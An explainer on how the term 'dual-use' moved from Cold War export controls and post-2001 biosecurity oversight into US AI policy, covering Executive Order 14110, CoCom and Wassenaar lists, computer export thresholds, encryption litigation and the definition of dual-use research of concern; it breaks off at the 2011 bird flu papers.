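# How "dual-use" entered US AI policy from export controls and biosecurity

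## What does "dual-use" mean, and why does the choice of word matter?

"Dual-use" is a term from arms control for things with both civilian and military uses. An early-2017 explainer in The Conversation gives the example of thiodiglycol, a common solvent found in some cosmetics that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden brought the term into AI policy by signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order called the AI models that most worried the government "dual-use foundation models" and told the Commerce Department to make their developers report on training, security and test results. The drafters could have used "high-risk model" or "advanced model" with the same definition, but they chose a term that had been used in weapons policy for decades.

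A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. President Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

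### One program, five meanings

Laws, treaties and codes of conduct use "dual-use" for at least four contrasts: civilian versus military, peaceful versus non-peaceful, legitimate versus illegitimate, and benevolent versus malevolent. People who buy equipment for armies use the term in a fifth sense, as praise. The differences between these meanings become clear when someone applies them to a real case.

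A good example is a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn. In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked its owner, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, for a talk on how such software might go wrong. The firm's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, normally used toxicity data to steer the program away from dangerous side effects. For the talk, they steered it towards toxic molecules resembling the nerve agent VX. Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, reported that the program produced 40,000 substances overnight on a 2015 Mac. These included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX.

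Suppose three other groups get hold of MegaSyn: an army medical laboratory looking for a nerve-agent antidote, a government weapons laboratory looking for a new nerve agent, and a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995.

The civilian-or-military contrast puts the antidote and the new weapon in the same category, because soldiers want both. The cult is not an army, so the most frightening user is classed as civilian, along with the pharmacists, or not classed at all. These groupings look absurd as ethics because the contrast was never meant to sort good uses from bad. According to the explainer in The Conversation, dual use in this sense is about control, and both uses may be valuable as long as a country keeps authority over its technology.

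If the distinction is instead between peaceful and non-peaceful uses, the antidote moves to the peaceful side. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 exempts toxic chemicals meant for industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes", and it permits work on protection against chemical weapons. Someone still has to decide what counts as peaceful. Kanetake's *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, a study of export-control law, describes a long dispute over "biodefence", the practice of developing dangerous agents to prepare against them. From 1997 to 2000, for example, American researchers rebuilt Soviet bomblets for spreading biological weapons, and the US government maintained that the purpose was protection.

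Whether a use is legitimate depends mostly on the user's standing. The cult's use is clearly illegitimate. The weapons laboratory is harder to classify because its own government has authorised it but a treaty may forbid it, so the answer depends on which law one applies. The United Nations Security Council made a similar distinction in 2004, when its Resolution 1540 singled out "non-state actors" who seek weapons of mass destruction. But Kanetake points out that private companies and research institutes are also non-state actors, and this category includes Collaborations Pharmaceuticals.

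That leaves motive. Ekins and Urbina meant well and the cult doesn't, but the staff of the weapons laboratory would say they were defending their country. Whether to believe them depends on one's view of weapons. The philosopher John Forge's *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009), one of the more careful attempts to define the term, counts all weapons innovation as bad, even by friendly states. The note assumes this, though Forge has argued for it in other work. A University of Pennsylvania ethicist replied in effect, in a letter to the policy journal Issues in Science and Technology titled *Limits of Dual Use* (2018), that only the most ardent pacifist rejects weapons altogether. Judging by motive also leaves out accidental harm, which some definitions include. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), by Harris, Acton and Lin, cites a University of Maryland proposal that covers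 well-meant biology research whose harm is inadvertent.

In the fifth sense, dual use is no cause for concern. Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, explained in the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and National Security* (1997) that American industry had overtaken the Defense Department in research spending in 1965. The department could no longer afford a separate defense industry, so it would buy commercial technology and adapt it. If the army medical laboratory bought a licence for MegaSyn, it would be doing what this policy intended. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* still uses the term this way, advising start-ups on selling to commercial and military customers at the same time. Reppy, in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty*, traces both the restrictive and the welcoming policies to a single Cold War concept, which served to keep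 advanced technology from hostile states and to get more civilian technology into American weapons.

MegaSyn is dual-use under every definition, but which uses count as bad changes from one definition to the next, and under the last one none do. This confusion has practical consequences. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, separate three functions of the term: describing a technology, justifying a regulation such as an export control, and passing moral judgement. They argue that speakers move from description to judgement without noticing. A speaker can start by observing that a language model has military applications and end by suggesting that it is a kind of weapon, using "dual-use" for both. Writing on AI had already moved some way towards moral judgement by 2022, when *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, a study of AI research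 in civilian and defense settings, described a shift from civilian and military purposes to "beneficial" and "harmful" ones.

### If everything is dual-use, what does the word select?

Critics of the term usually object that it excludes nothing. Kanetake gives the example of a golf club, which can be used as a bludgeon. Forge lists scissors, nails, batteries, mobile phones and fertilizer. In a 2025 letter to Issues in Science and Technology, *Google "Toaster Laser"*, an Australian law lecturer says that even a toaster has a military application.

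The complaint is correct, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. The law lecturer would drop the term and talk instead about who is at risk, of what, and how it might happen. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), Sam Weiss Evans, who studies the governance of biology, wants biosecurity officials to accept that "all research is inherently dual use" and to stop assuming that danger exists only in the places they already watch.

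Neither conclusion helps an official decide which shipments to stop. For that, a regime needs a second test to narrow the enormous number of things that could be misused to a manageable few. Forge argues that if the mere possibility of misuse were enough, the category would be "unmanageably large" and control would be hopeless. Forge instead proposes a test based on actual conditions. An item counts as dual-use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will build it into an improvised one, provided that weapons were not its main purpose. The classification then varies with time and place. Fertilizer may qualify in a country with a bombing campaign but not in Iceland, and scissors qualify between the airport security screen and the baggage hall.

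That is sensible but very hard to administer, because it requires a new judgement each time. Governments have preferred tests that an exporter, a laboratory or a company can apply without guessing anyone's intentions. Three of these tests matter for AI. Export control relies mainly on a list of items. Biosecurity oversight in the United States developed around a list of dangerous agents and worrying experiments. The 2023 order used a capability threshold, based on what a model can do or could easily be modified to do, and used training compute as a temporary proxy to decide who had to report.

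A list of items can catch harmless things. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (Markussen, 2025) recounts how a Norwegian district court sentenced a professor to eight months in prison because four Iranian doctoral researchers had access to the laboratory's scanning electron microscope, a kind of instrument that companies have sold since the 1960s. The professor was later acquitted. Lists also raise a conceptual worry. Hähnel observes in *Conceptualizing dual use* (2024) that the European Union's legal definition settles which materials count as dual-use without explaining what they have in common. A list of pathogens, by contrast, can miss whatever is new. Evans complains that the United States put most of its oversight resources into research that officials already knew to be a concern and overlooked other areas, including the combination of AI and biology.

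MegaSyn would have fallen outside the 2023 category. It is not a foundation model, because it does little besides design molecules, and it used far too little compute. Even at a generous ten trillion operations a second, six hours on the 2015 Mac comes to about 2 × 10^17 operations, and the 10^26 threshold is more than 400 million times higher. Yet Ekins and Urbina's team had briefed the White House science office on the experiment, which remains one of the best-known demonstrations of AI's dual-use character.

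Arguably, the threshold should have excluded it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs have repeatedly shown how far theory is from practice, and a list of molecules is a long way from a weapon. Either way, the second test determined the outcome, and the word "dual-use" had no effect on it.

### How to tell whether the word mattered

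If the second test determines what the policy covers, the label "dual-use" may make no difference. If the label does matter, its effect should be visible in the legal powers the government could use, the political support the policy attracted, and the harms that officials set aside.

The term "dual-use" may matter because it gave the government legal powers. The order based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. The strongest evidence that the term brought such powers would be a law that applies to "dual-use" things and would not have applied to the same model under another name. Testimony from the drafters that they chose the term to strengthen their legal position would be weaker evidence. The claim is wrong if the statute would have covered the same companies whatever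 the order called their products.

The claim about support is that "dual-use" gave Republicans and Democrats a way to agree on AI. If that is true, members of both parties should have used the word themselves in bills and hearings, and proposals framed this way should have done better than similar ones framed otherwise. The claim would be weaker if the support existed before the word arrived or came from rivalry with China. Trump's cancellation of the order is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because he revoked the whole order at once, including a good deal about civil rights and labor unions. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, uses the category "covered frontier model", but the Congressional Research Service describes it as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, so the idea may have survived without the label.

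The last claim is that security talk pushed aside civilian consumer harms, meaning harms to people as customers, workers, tenants, patients or citizens. This can't be true in its crudest form, because the order's opening principles in the Federal Register name discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, along with fraud and invasions of privacy. A version worth testing is that security got the binding duties, staff and money while the other harms got statements of principle. Figures from before and after 2023 would help test it. The claim would be weaker if consumer agencies kept enforcing their own laws at the same pace, or if these harms were already neglected before 2023. Biology offers a partial precedent. In the 2018 exchange in Issues in Science and Technology, an arms-control scholar at the University of Bradford wanted to keep the term for military matters, but agreed that concentrating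 on dual-use research of concern had distorted debate and led people to neglect less immediate kinds of misuse.

All three claims are hard to establish because so much else was happening at the time. In 2023 models were improving fast, and the United States was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls those chip controls the toothier part of American policy on frontier AI, and they needed no new category of model. The same paper compares the order's threshold of 10^26 operations with the European Union's AI Act, which sets a similar threshold at 10^25 and calls the models above it general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". European legislators therefore adopted much the same test without the vocabulary of arms control, so that vocabulary can hardly explain the test.

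If the order used "advanced" instead of "dual-use" throughout, every duty in it would stay the same, because the order defines the phrase for its own purposes. Any effect of the word must therefore have come from outside the text. It could have come through other laws that already used the word, through which government office seemed the natural one to take charge, or through the comparisons the word prompted, such as model weights to contraband and AI companies to arms suppliers. The first can be checked by reading statutes. The other two are harder to check, and the best evidence on whether the word shaped policy or merely accompanied it would be cases where the label changed but the policy didn't, or where the policy changed under the same label.

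## How did export controls use the word?

The *Export Control Act of 1949* laid the foundation of American export control without using the word "dual-use". It let the President "prohibit or curtail" the export of any articles, materials or supplies, "including technical data". Its purposes were economic as well as foreign policy and national security. War-damaged countries were bidding for American goods, so Congress wanted to keep scarce materials at home and hold prices down. An item didn't need a military application to come under the act, and apart from a partial exemption for surplus crops, the President could choose what to control.

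The Senate report on the bill already contained the idea of dual use. It called for close scrutiny of industrial materials with "direct or indirect military significance", to complement the existing controls on arms (quoted in Wallerstein and Snyder, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, 1991).

### CoCom's third list

Refusing to sell the Soviet Union a machine tool achieves little if a French firm sells it one instead. In 1949 the United States and its European allies therefore created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris from 1950 until its members disbanded it in 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) reports that CoCom had no treaty behind it and probably no written agreement at all. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and it couldn't enforce them. American aid held it together at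 first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with the East came to about $1.8 billion.

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial and commercial goods. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, the industrial list covered "dual-use items" that were nominally civilian but had military potential, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Members seldom disputed the controls on weapons and reactors, so most of CoCom's work concerned the industrial list.

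Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens looked for the origin of the term and found nothing earlier than 1993. But the 1979 report uses "dual-use" without defining it, so officials had presumably been saying it for some time.

In export controls, "dual-use" meant roughly "worth controlling, but neither a weapon nor nuclear". The member countries bargained over which civilian goods belonged on the industrial list, since the word itself didn't determine this, and sorted the goods by how strictly they wanted to control them. They agreed not to sell the Communist bloc anything on the first part of the list without an exception, to sell goods on the second part only up to a fixed quantity, and to monitor how buyers used goods on the third.

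An estimate reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment puts the number of embargoed items at 86 in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, 118 in July 1958 and 149 in March 1976. The goods can't have changed that much, and the office attributed the swings to relations with the Soviet Union and to European members who wanted more trade. The value of exceptions also grew, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Although the United States had the strictest national list, it asked for about half of them. The office thought this was likely because computers were among the most frequent entries on the list and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier.

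### From products to know-how

In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued that this system controlled the wrong things. The task force's report for the Defense Science Board, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments. It covered airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, and ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another. Turnkey factories, licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures ranked highest. Trade exhibits, commercial literature and the sale of products without maintenance data ranked lowest.

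The task force reasoned that buyers can rarely learn current manufacturing methods by reverse engineering a finished machine, but that a team of engineers who stay for two years can pass on nearly everything. It therefore wanted to lift controls on most products and control design and manufacturing know-how, along with the "keystone" equipment that completes a production line. It stressed that know-how cannot be taken back once released.

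The task force also had little faith in the end-use statements that exporters relied on, in which buyers declared what they would do with a product. The conditions of sale for large computers could include resident staff and detailed monthly accounts of the machine's use, but this left the seller to report its own customer. The task force preferred a capability test based on what a product enables its user to do. In this respect, the Bucy report is closer to the 2023 order than CoCom's lists were.

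Congress endorsed the approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and called for a Militarily Critical Technologies List. The task force had complained that the existing control list was too long, but *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the new one as a classified document of many hundreds of pages. Attention to know-how also led officials to intervene in scientific meetings. In February 1980 the government told the American Vacuum Society that it would need an export licence before admitting scientists from the Communist bloc to a conference on bubble memory, a form of computer storage.

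The government needed no new kind of power to control knowledge, since the Export Control Act of 1949 already covered technical data. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), John Krige and Mario Daniels trace attempts to control intangible knowledge back to the 1940s and say they became central to policy in the 1970s. The priority had moved from machines to methods, and people still called both "dual-use".

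CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, put the word in an official title. It maintains a List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies alongside a list of conventional arms. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) dates the arrangement to negotiations that ended in July 1996. Wassenaar is much weaker than CoCom. Members report their sales and refusals to each other, but each makes its own licensing decisions, and none can block another's. A member may even sell an item that another has just refused to sell to the same buyer. Krige and Daniels count 42 members, including Russia, the main successor to the Soviet Union, which CoCom existed to contain.

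*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) identifies three assumptions behind international export control, namely that governments know whom the controls are meant to target, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items to be controlled. The first assumption had weakened by 1996 because Wassenaar has no official target, so more depended on defining the items. This may be why "dual-use", which had described one of CoCom's lists, became part of the name of CoCom's replacement, though the evidence is circumstantial.

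### Three definitions

American law has defined "dual-use" at least three times since then. The first two definitions come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The first dates from 1996 and was still in force in the 2010 edition of BIS's *Export Administration Regulations*. The second, in BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), was still current in March 2025. The third is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

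| Text | Civilian side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| EAR, 1996 wording | Commercial or civil applications | Military and other strategic uses, such as nuclear |
| EAR, 2013 wording | Civil applications | Terrorism, and military or mass-destruction-weapon applications |
| ECRA, 2018 | Civilian applications | Military, terrorism, mass-destruction-weapon or law-enforcement applications |

The 1996 text calls "dual use" a "convenient term" for distinguishing the items Commerce controls from those that the State Department, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control. The term helped exporters work out which office to write to. The same paragraph says that the EAR also apply to some items with only civil uses.

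By 2013, the Obama administration was moving less sensitive military parts from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce, so the EAR covered purely civilian items, items with both uses and some purely military ones. The 2013 text doesn't mention dual use in its test of coverage. Broadly, the EAR cover any item that warrants control, unless another agency has exclusive control of it or the rules exclude it. The 2018 statute is similar. It defines "dual-use", but it defines an "item" as any commodity, software or technology, and its policy statement refers to controlling "items". Proving that a product had no military use therefore wouldn't help show that the EAR didn't apply to it.

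Each wider definition seems to describe what officials were already doing. The 2010 edition still had the old definition, but it listed limiting certain countries' "terrorism support capability" among the purposes of the controls. Law enforcement was added to the definition in 2018, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had reminded exporters in its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) that computers for fingerprint work could need a licence for "crime control" reasons.

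The law-enforcement addition blurs the old distinction between civilian and military uses, because most police forces are civilian. A facial-recognition system sold to a police force can now count as dual-use even if no military uses it. The concern is what a government might do to its own people, and ECRA lists protecting human rights among its foreign-policy aims.

### How a control works

An American company that wants to sell a fast computer to a university abroad first checks whether the computer is subject to the EAR, as nearly everything of American origin is. It then looks for the computer on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. Many fast computers fall under 4A003, where the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. Software and technology have their own letters, so a machine and the knowledge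 of how to build it can have separate entries.

The company next checks whether the reason for control means it needs a licence for the destination. The same computer may need no licence for Canada, need one for China and have almost no chance of approval for North Korea. Some sales qualify for a licence exception, which lets the company ship without a licence if it meets stated conditions. Otherwise, it applies to BIS for a licence. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) set out the timetable in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. Commerce has nine days to act on the application or refer it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it, and a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disagreements can go through three interagency committees and then to the President. The committees must finish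 within 90 days of the application's registration, but the President has no deadline.

An item that isn't on the list can still need a licence because of who will use it or what for. These end-use, or "catch-all", controls grew under President George H. W. Bush as attention moved from the Soviet bloc to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They depend on knowing where exports end up, which is hard to track. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The United States wanted the computers back, and after two years of negotiation Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

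Several end-use rules also let BIS privately notify a single exporter that a particular export now needs a licence because the risk of diversion to a forbidden use is too high. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the rules. BIS can send one without changing the control list or publishing a notice, so a competitor selling the same product may not hear of it. In August 2022 Nvidia received such a notice for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, which became public because Nvidia had to tell its investors. BIS issued a general rule on advanced chips that October. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its AI models.

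Exports can also happen without anything leaving the country. ECRA's definition of "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. If an engineer at a chip company shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, or just describes them aloud, the law treats it much as if the company had sent the designs to China. Fergusson and colleagues report that BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licences in 2019, about 4 percent of the licences submitted to it, and that about 44 percent of the deemed-export licences concerned Chinese nationals.

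The main exclusion from the EAR is for published material. Technology and software generally fall outside the rules once their owner has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish are treated similarly. The reasons are partly practical, since there is little point in licensing what anyone can download, and partly constitutional. One odd result is that a company may need a licence to send a controlled design to a single Chinese customer but not to lawfully post the same design for the whole world. The exclusion therefore matters a great deal to AI developers who release their model weights publicly.

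### Discretion and the courts

Wallerstein and Snyder identify two principles of the 1949 act that survived "virtually intact" to 1991. The executive had broad authority to decide what needed a licence, run the licensing system and punish violations. The executive's rule-making, including the choice of items for the list, was largely exempt from public comment and "virtually immune from judicial review".

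The second principle came from a short section of the 1949 act. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and defend their decisions in court. Congress exempted export control from all of the 1946 act except the provisions on public information. ECRA keeps the exemption, which now expressly covers the sections on judicial review. BIS may still ask for comments, and often does. A company that loses a licence can appeal inside the Commerce Department, for instance by showing that foreign suppliers offer the same product. It can also bring a constitutional claim, but it generally can't ask a judge to decide that BIS was unreasonable.

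This discretion continued even when Congress let the export-control law expire, which it did repeatedly, because each time the President kept the regulations going under emergency powers. According to Fergusson and colleagues, the system ran this way for almost 24 years, from 1994 to 2018, apart from one ten-month renewal of the law. ECRA then gave the system a permanent statute and required the President to set up a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies", which led within months to a notice that listed AI.

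Both principles are about thirty years older than the earliest use of "dual-use" mentioned above. They arose from controlling exports and did not depend on what officials called the goods.

### How a computer threshold ages

A list entry often contains a number that ordinary products can later exceed, as happened with computers. Commerce measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 it defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS and required a licence for exports above that level. In 1994 it raised the definition to 1,500 MTOPS. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 level.

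In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single threshold with four tiers of countries. Western Europe and Japan, in Tier 1, needed no licence. Tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Asia, had a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS. Buyers in Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could expect to be refused a licence. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Sales to military buyers in those countries needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, and sales to civilian buyers needed one above 7,000. The civilian threshold later rose.

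| Change announced | Level above which a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed an individual licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. The separate threshold for military buyers disappeared in August 2000.

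Congress tried to slow these increases. In November 1997 it required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and it made the President wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that level. Because of this delay, one new level lasted only 22 days. President Clinton reported in August 2000 that the notification level would rise to 28,000 MTOPS, and the change took effect on 26 February 2001, according to the Federal Register (2000). By then he had already announced the next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, which the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) says took effect on 20 March 2001.

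In practice, the controls covered computers somewhat faster than what anyone could buy, and the threshold rose as commercial computers got faster. The official reason for choosing 28,000 MTOPS was that computers up to that speed were widely available, which made it a "realistic and enforceable control level". The threshold reportedly rose to 190,000 because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new chips would have run at exactly that speed.

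That made the controls enforceable but did little to tie them to how dangerous a computer could be. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The 1996 threshold for military buyers in Tier 3 was twice that. According to the General Accounting Office (1998), a Stanford study that helped shape the 1996 policy found that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become increasingly ineffective and harm the credibility of the whole system. A threshold low enough to cover the computers weapons designers needed would also have required licenses for ordinary office computers.

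Buyers could also get around the threshold by linking cheaper computers together. The General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2000) found that clusters of readily available components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. It includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Officials at Los Alamos pointed out that a cluster is harder to run than to build, so it wasn't a perfect substitute for a single machine. But the auditors, who worked for Congress, concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. They also found that the President's reports had covered only some of the military uses that the law required them to assess.

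Defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect common standard was better than none. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced it with a measure in weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second. The threshold under the new measure would also have to be raised repeatedly.

The 10^26 threshold in the 2023 order counts the total operations used to train a model, whereas MTOPS measured a computer's speed. A faster chip doesn't put a model over the threshold, but it makes reaching the threshold cheaper. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, much as machines below the MTOPS limit could be clustered to reach the same speed as one above it.

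### Encryption moves to the dual-use list

Until 1996 the United States treated most strong encryption software as a munition under State Department rules. In 1994 the department allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in it, but refused permission for a disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected the free-speech claim. The judge also declined to review the disk's classification as a munition, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

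In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List, which classed it as dual-use. Exporters of strong encryption still generally needed a licence, although companies that promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys got easier terms for some products. The new rules also denied encryption software the usual exclusion for published material. Source code could still be exported freely in print, but not in electronic form. Clinton's order justified controlling the software by what it does rather than by any information it conveys.

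The label changed from "munition" to "dual-use" and a different department took over, but most of the restrictions stayed. This is about as close as export control comes to testing the effect of the word alone.

The courts had more effect. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint on speech. A federal judge in San Francisco agreed, first about the State Department's rules and then, in 1997, about Commerce's. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the second ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Authors could then generally post publicly available source code online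 without a licence if they notified the government.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may have more room to regulate code than other speech, because code also makes a computer do things. It didn't strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the lower court to consider the relaxed version.

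## How did biosecurity change its meaning?

Export controls mostly exempt published research, but in biology such research became a separate security concern after a crime that involved neither exports nor a foreign government.

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Officials soon said the sender was probably a US-based microbiologist who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, this raised doubts about scientists' trustworthiness as well as the security of their pathogens. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, who worked at an Army biodefence laboratory and died in 2008 before prosecutors charged anyone.

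Congress first tightened control of the pathogens themselves. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register the most dangerous ones, called "select agents", and barred certain people from possessing them. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, then examined whether the rules also covered the misuse of research. Its report, the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, MIT geneticist Gerald Fink.

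### From goods to knowledge

The committee contrasted its use of "dual use" with the civilian-or-military sense familiar from arms control. In biology, the term meant techniques that people can use "legitimately for human betterment" or misuse for bioterrorism. The possible misusers were "hostile governments and individuals", so they now included lone scientists as well as states.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already sorted work on pathogens by its purpose, permitting protective and other peaceful research. But the convention binds states, and the committee noted that its drafters never meant it to guard against individuals.

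The Fink report's summary distinguishes two dangers: someone might steal a pathogen from a laboratory, or might use the results and techniques of research to make a new one. The laws on select agents dealt with theft. The committee thought physical barriers could do little to stop techniques from spreading, because the equipment and expertise were available worldwide. It called the idea of guarding biotechnology like fissile material "futile."

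Its best-known example came from pest control. Australian researchers wanted to make mice infertile with an engineered mousepox virus. To strengthen the effect, they added the gene for interleukin-4, a molecule that regulates the immune system. The new virus killed 60 percent of infected mice, even in a strain genetically resistant to mousepox, and it also killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't endanger people, but it is related to smallpox. Critics said the paper, published in February 2001, gave terrorists a blueprint for a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine. The committee defended publication because other scientists had already published the technique and similar results, and because the paper warned vaccine researchers of a problem they needed to solve.

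The committee did want someone to look at such experiments before they began. It proposed review for seven classes of experiment with microbes.

| An experiment that would | The committee's example |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | A smallpox virus that resists the vaccine |
| Make a pathogen resist useful antibiotics or antivirals | Anthrax that resists ciprofloxacin |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Anthrax with an added toxin gene |
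| Make a pathogen spread more easily | A change in how well a carrier transmits a disease |
| Change which hosts a pathogen can infect | An animal disease that can now infect people |
| Help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection | A coating that hides it from antibody tests |
| Make it possible to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon | A pathogen stable enough to survive in the open |

These classes describe what an experiment would achieve, whichever organism it used. In that respect, they resemble the capability test that the Bucy task force wanted for exports in 1976.

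The committee was much more trusting than an export-control office. It wanted local biosafety committees, about 400 of which had registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to review research proposals first and pass difficult ones to a national committee and, if necessary, to the director of the NIH. Journals would police themselves. The government should classify any result it wanted to keep secret and leave the rest unrestricted, as a presidential directive had laid down in 1985. The Fink report's conclusions favoured better communication between scientists and government over efforts to "identify and prohibit certain areas of research".

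### What "of concern" added

The committee also asked for a standing advisory board. In 2004 the government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) and asked it to define the research that needed oversight. Since methods for making vaccines can often help someone make a weapon, "dual use" alone would have covered a large part of microbiology. The NSABB therefore tried to single out a subset of dual-use research in its *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006).

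The board's 2007 definition of dual use research of concern (DURC) covers work whose results could be "directly misapplied" to threaten public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment or materiel. Such results must also be ones that scientists could have "reasonably anticipated" from what they knew at the time.

"Reasonably anticipated" rules out far-fetched possibilities. A reviewer asks what an informed scientist would expect the work to produce, so neither good intentions nor an unforeseen result changes whether a project qualifies. "Directly misapplied" rules out findings that would need much more research before anyone could do harm with them. Without that limit, almost any basic discovery about infection would qualify. The 2006 draft also required enough "scope" to threaten national security, which would exclude a method that could harm only a few people.

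Two competent reviewers could apply the definition of DURC to the mousepox experiment and still disagree. The result surprised the researchers, but earlier work had shown that the same gene made a related virus more virulent in mice, so a reviewer could reasonably have anticipated it. It is less clear whether anyone could have misapplied the result directly, because a terrorist would have had to obtain smallpox virus, repeat the work in it and hope that people responded as the mice had.

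### The bird flu papers

The hardest case for the definition came in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it since 2003, but it rarely spread between people. Virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to spread easily, and two NIH-funded groups tried to find out.

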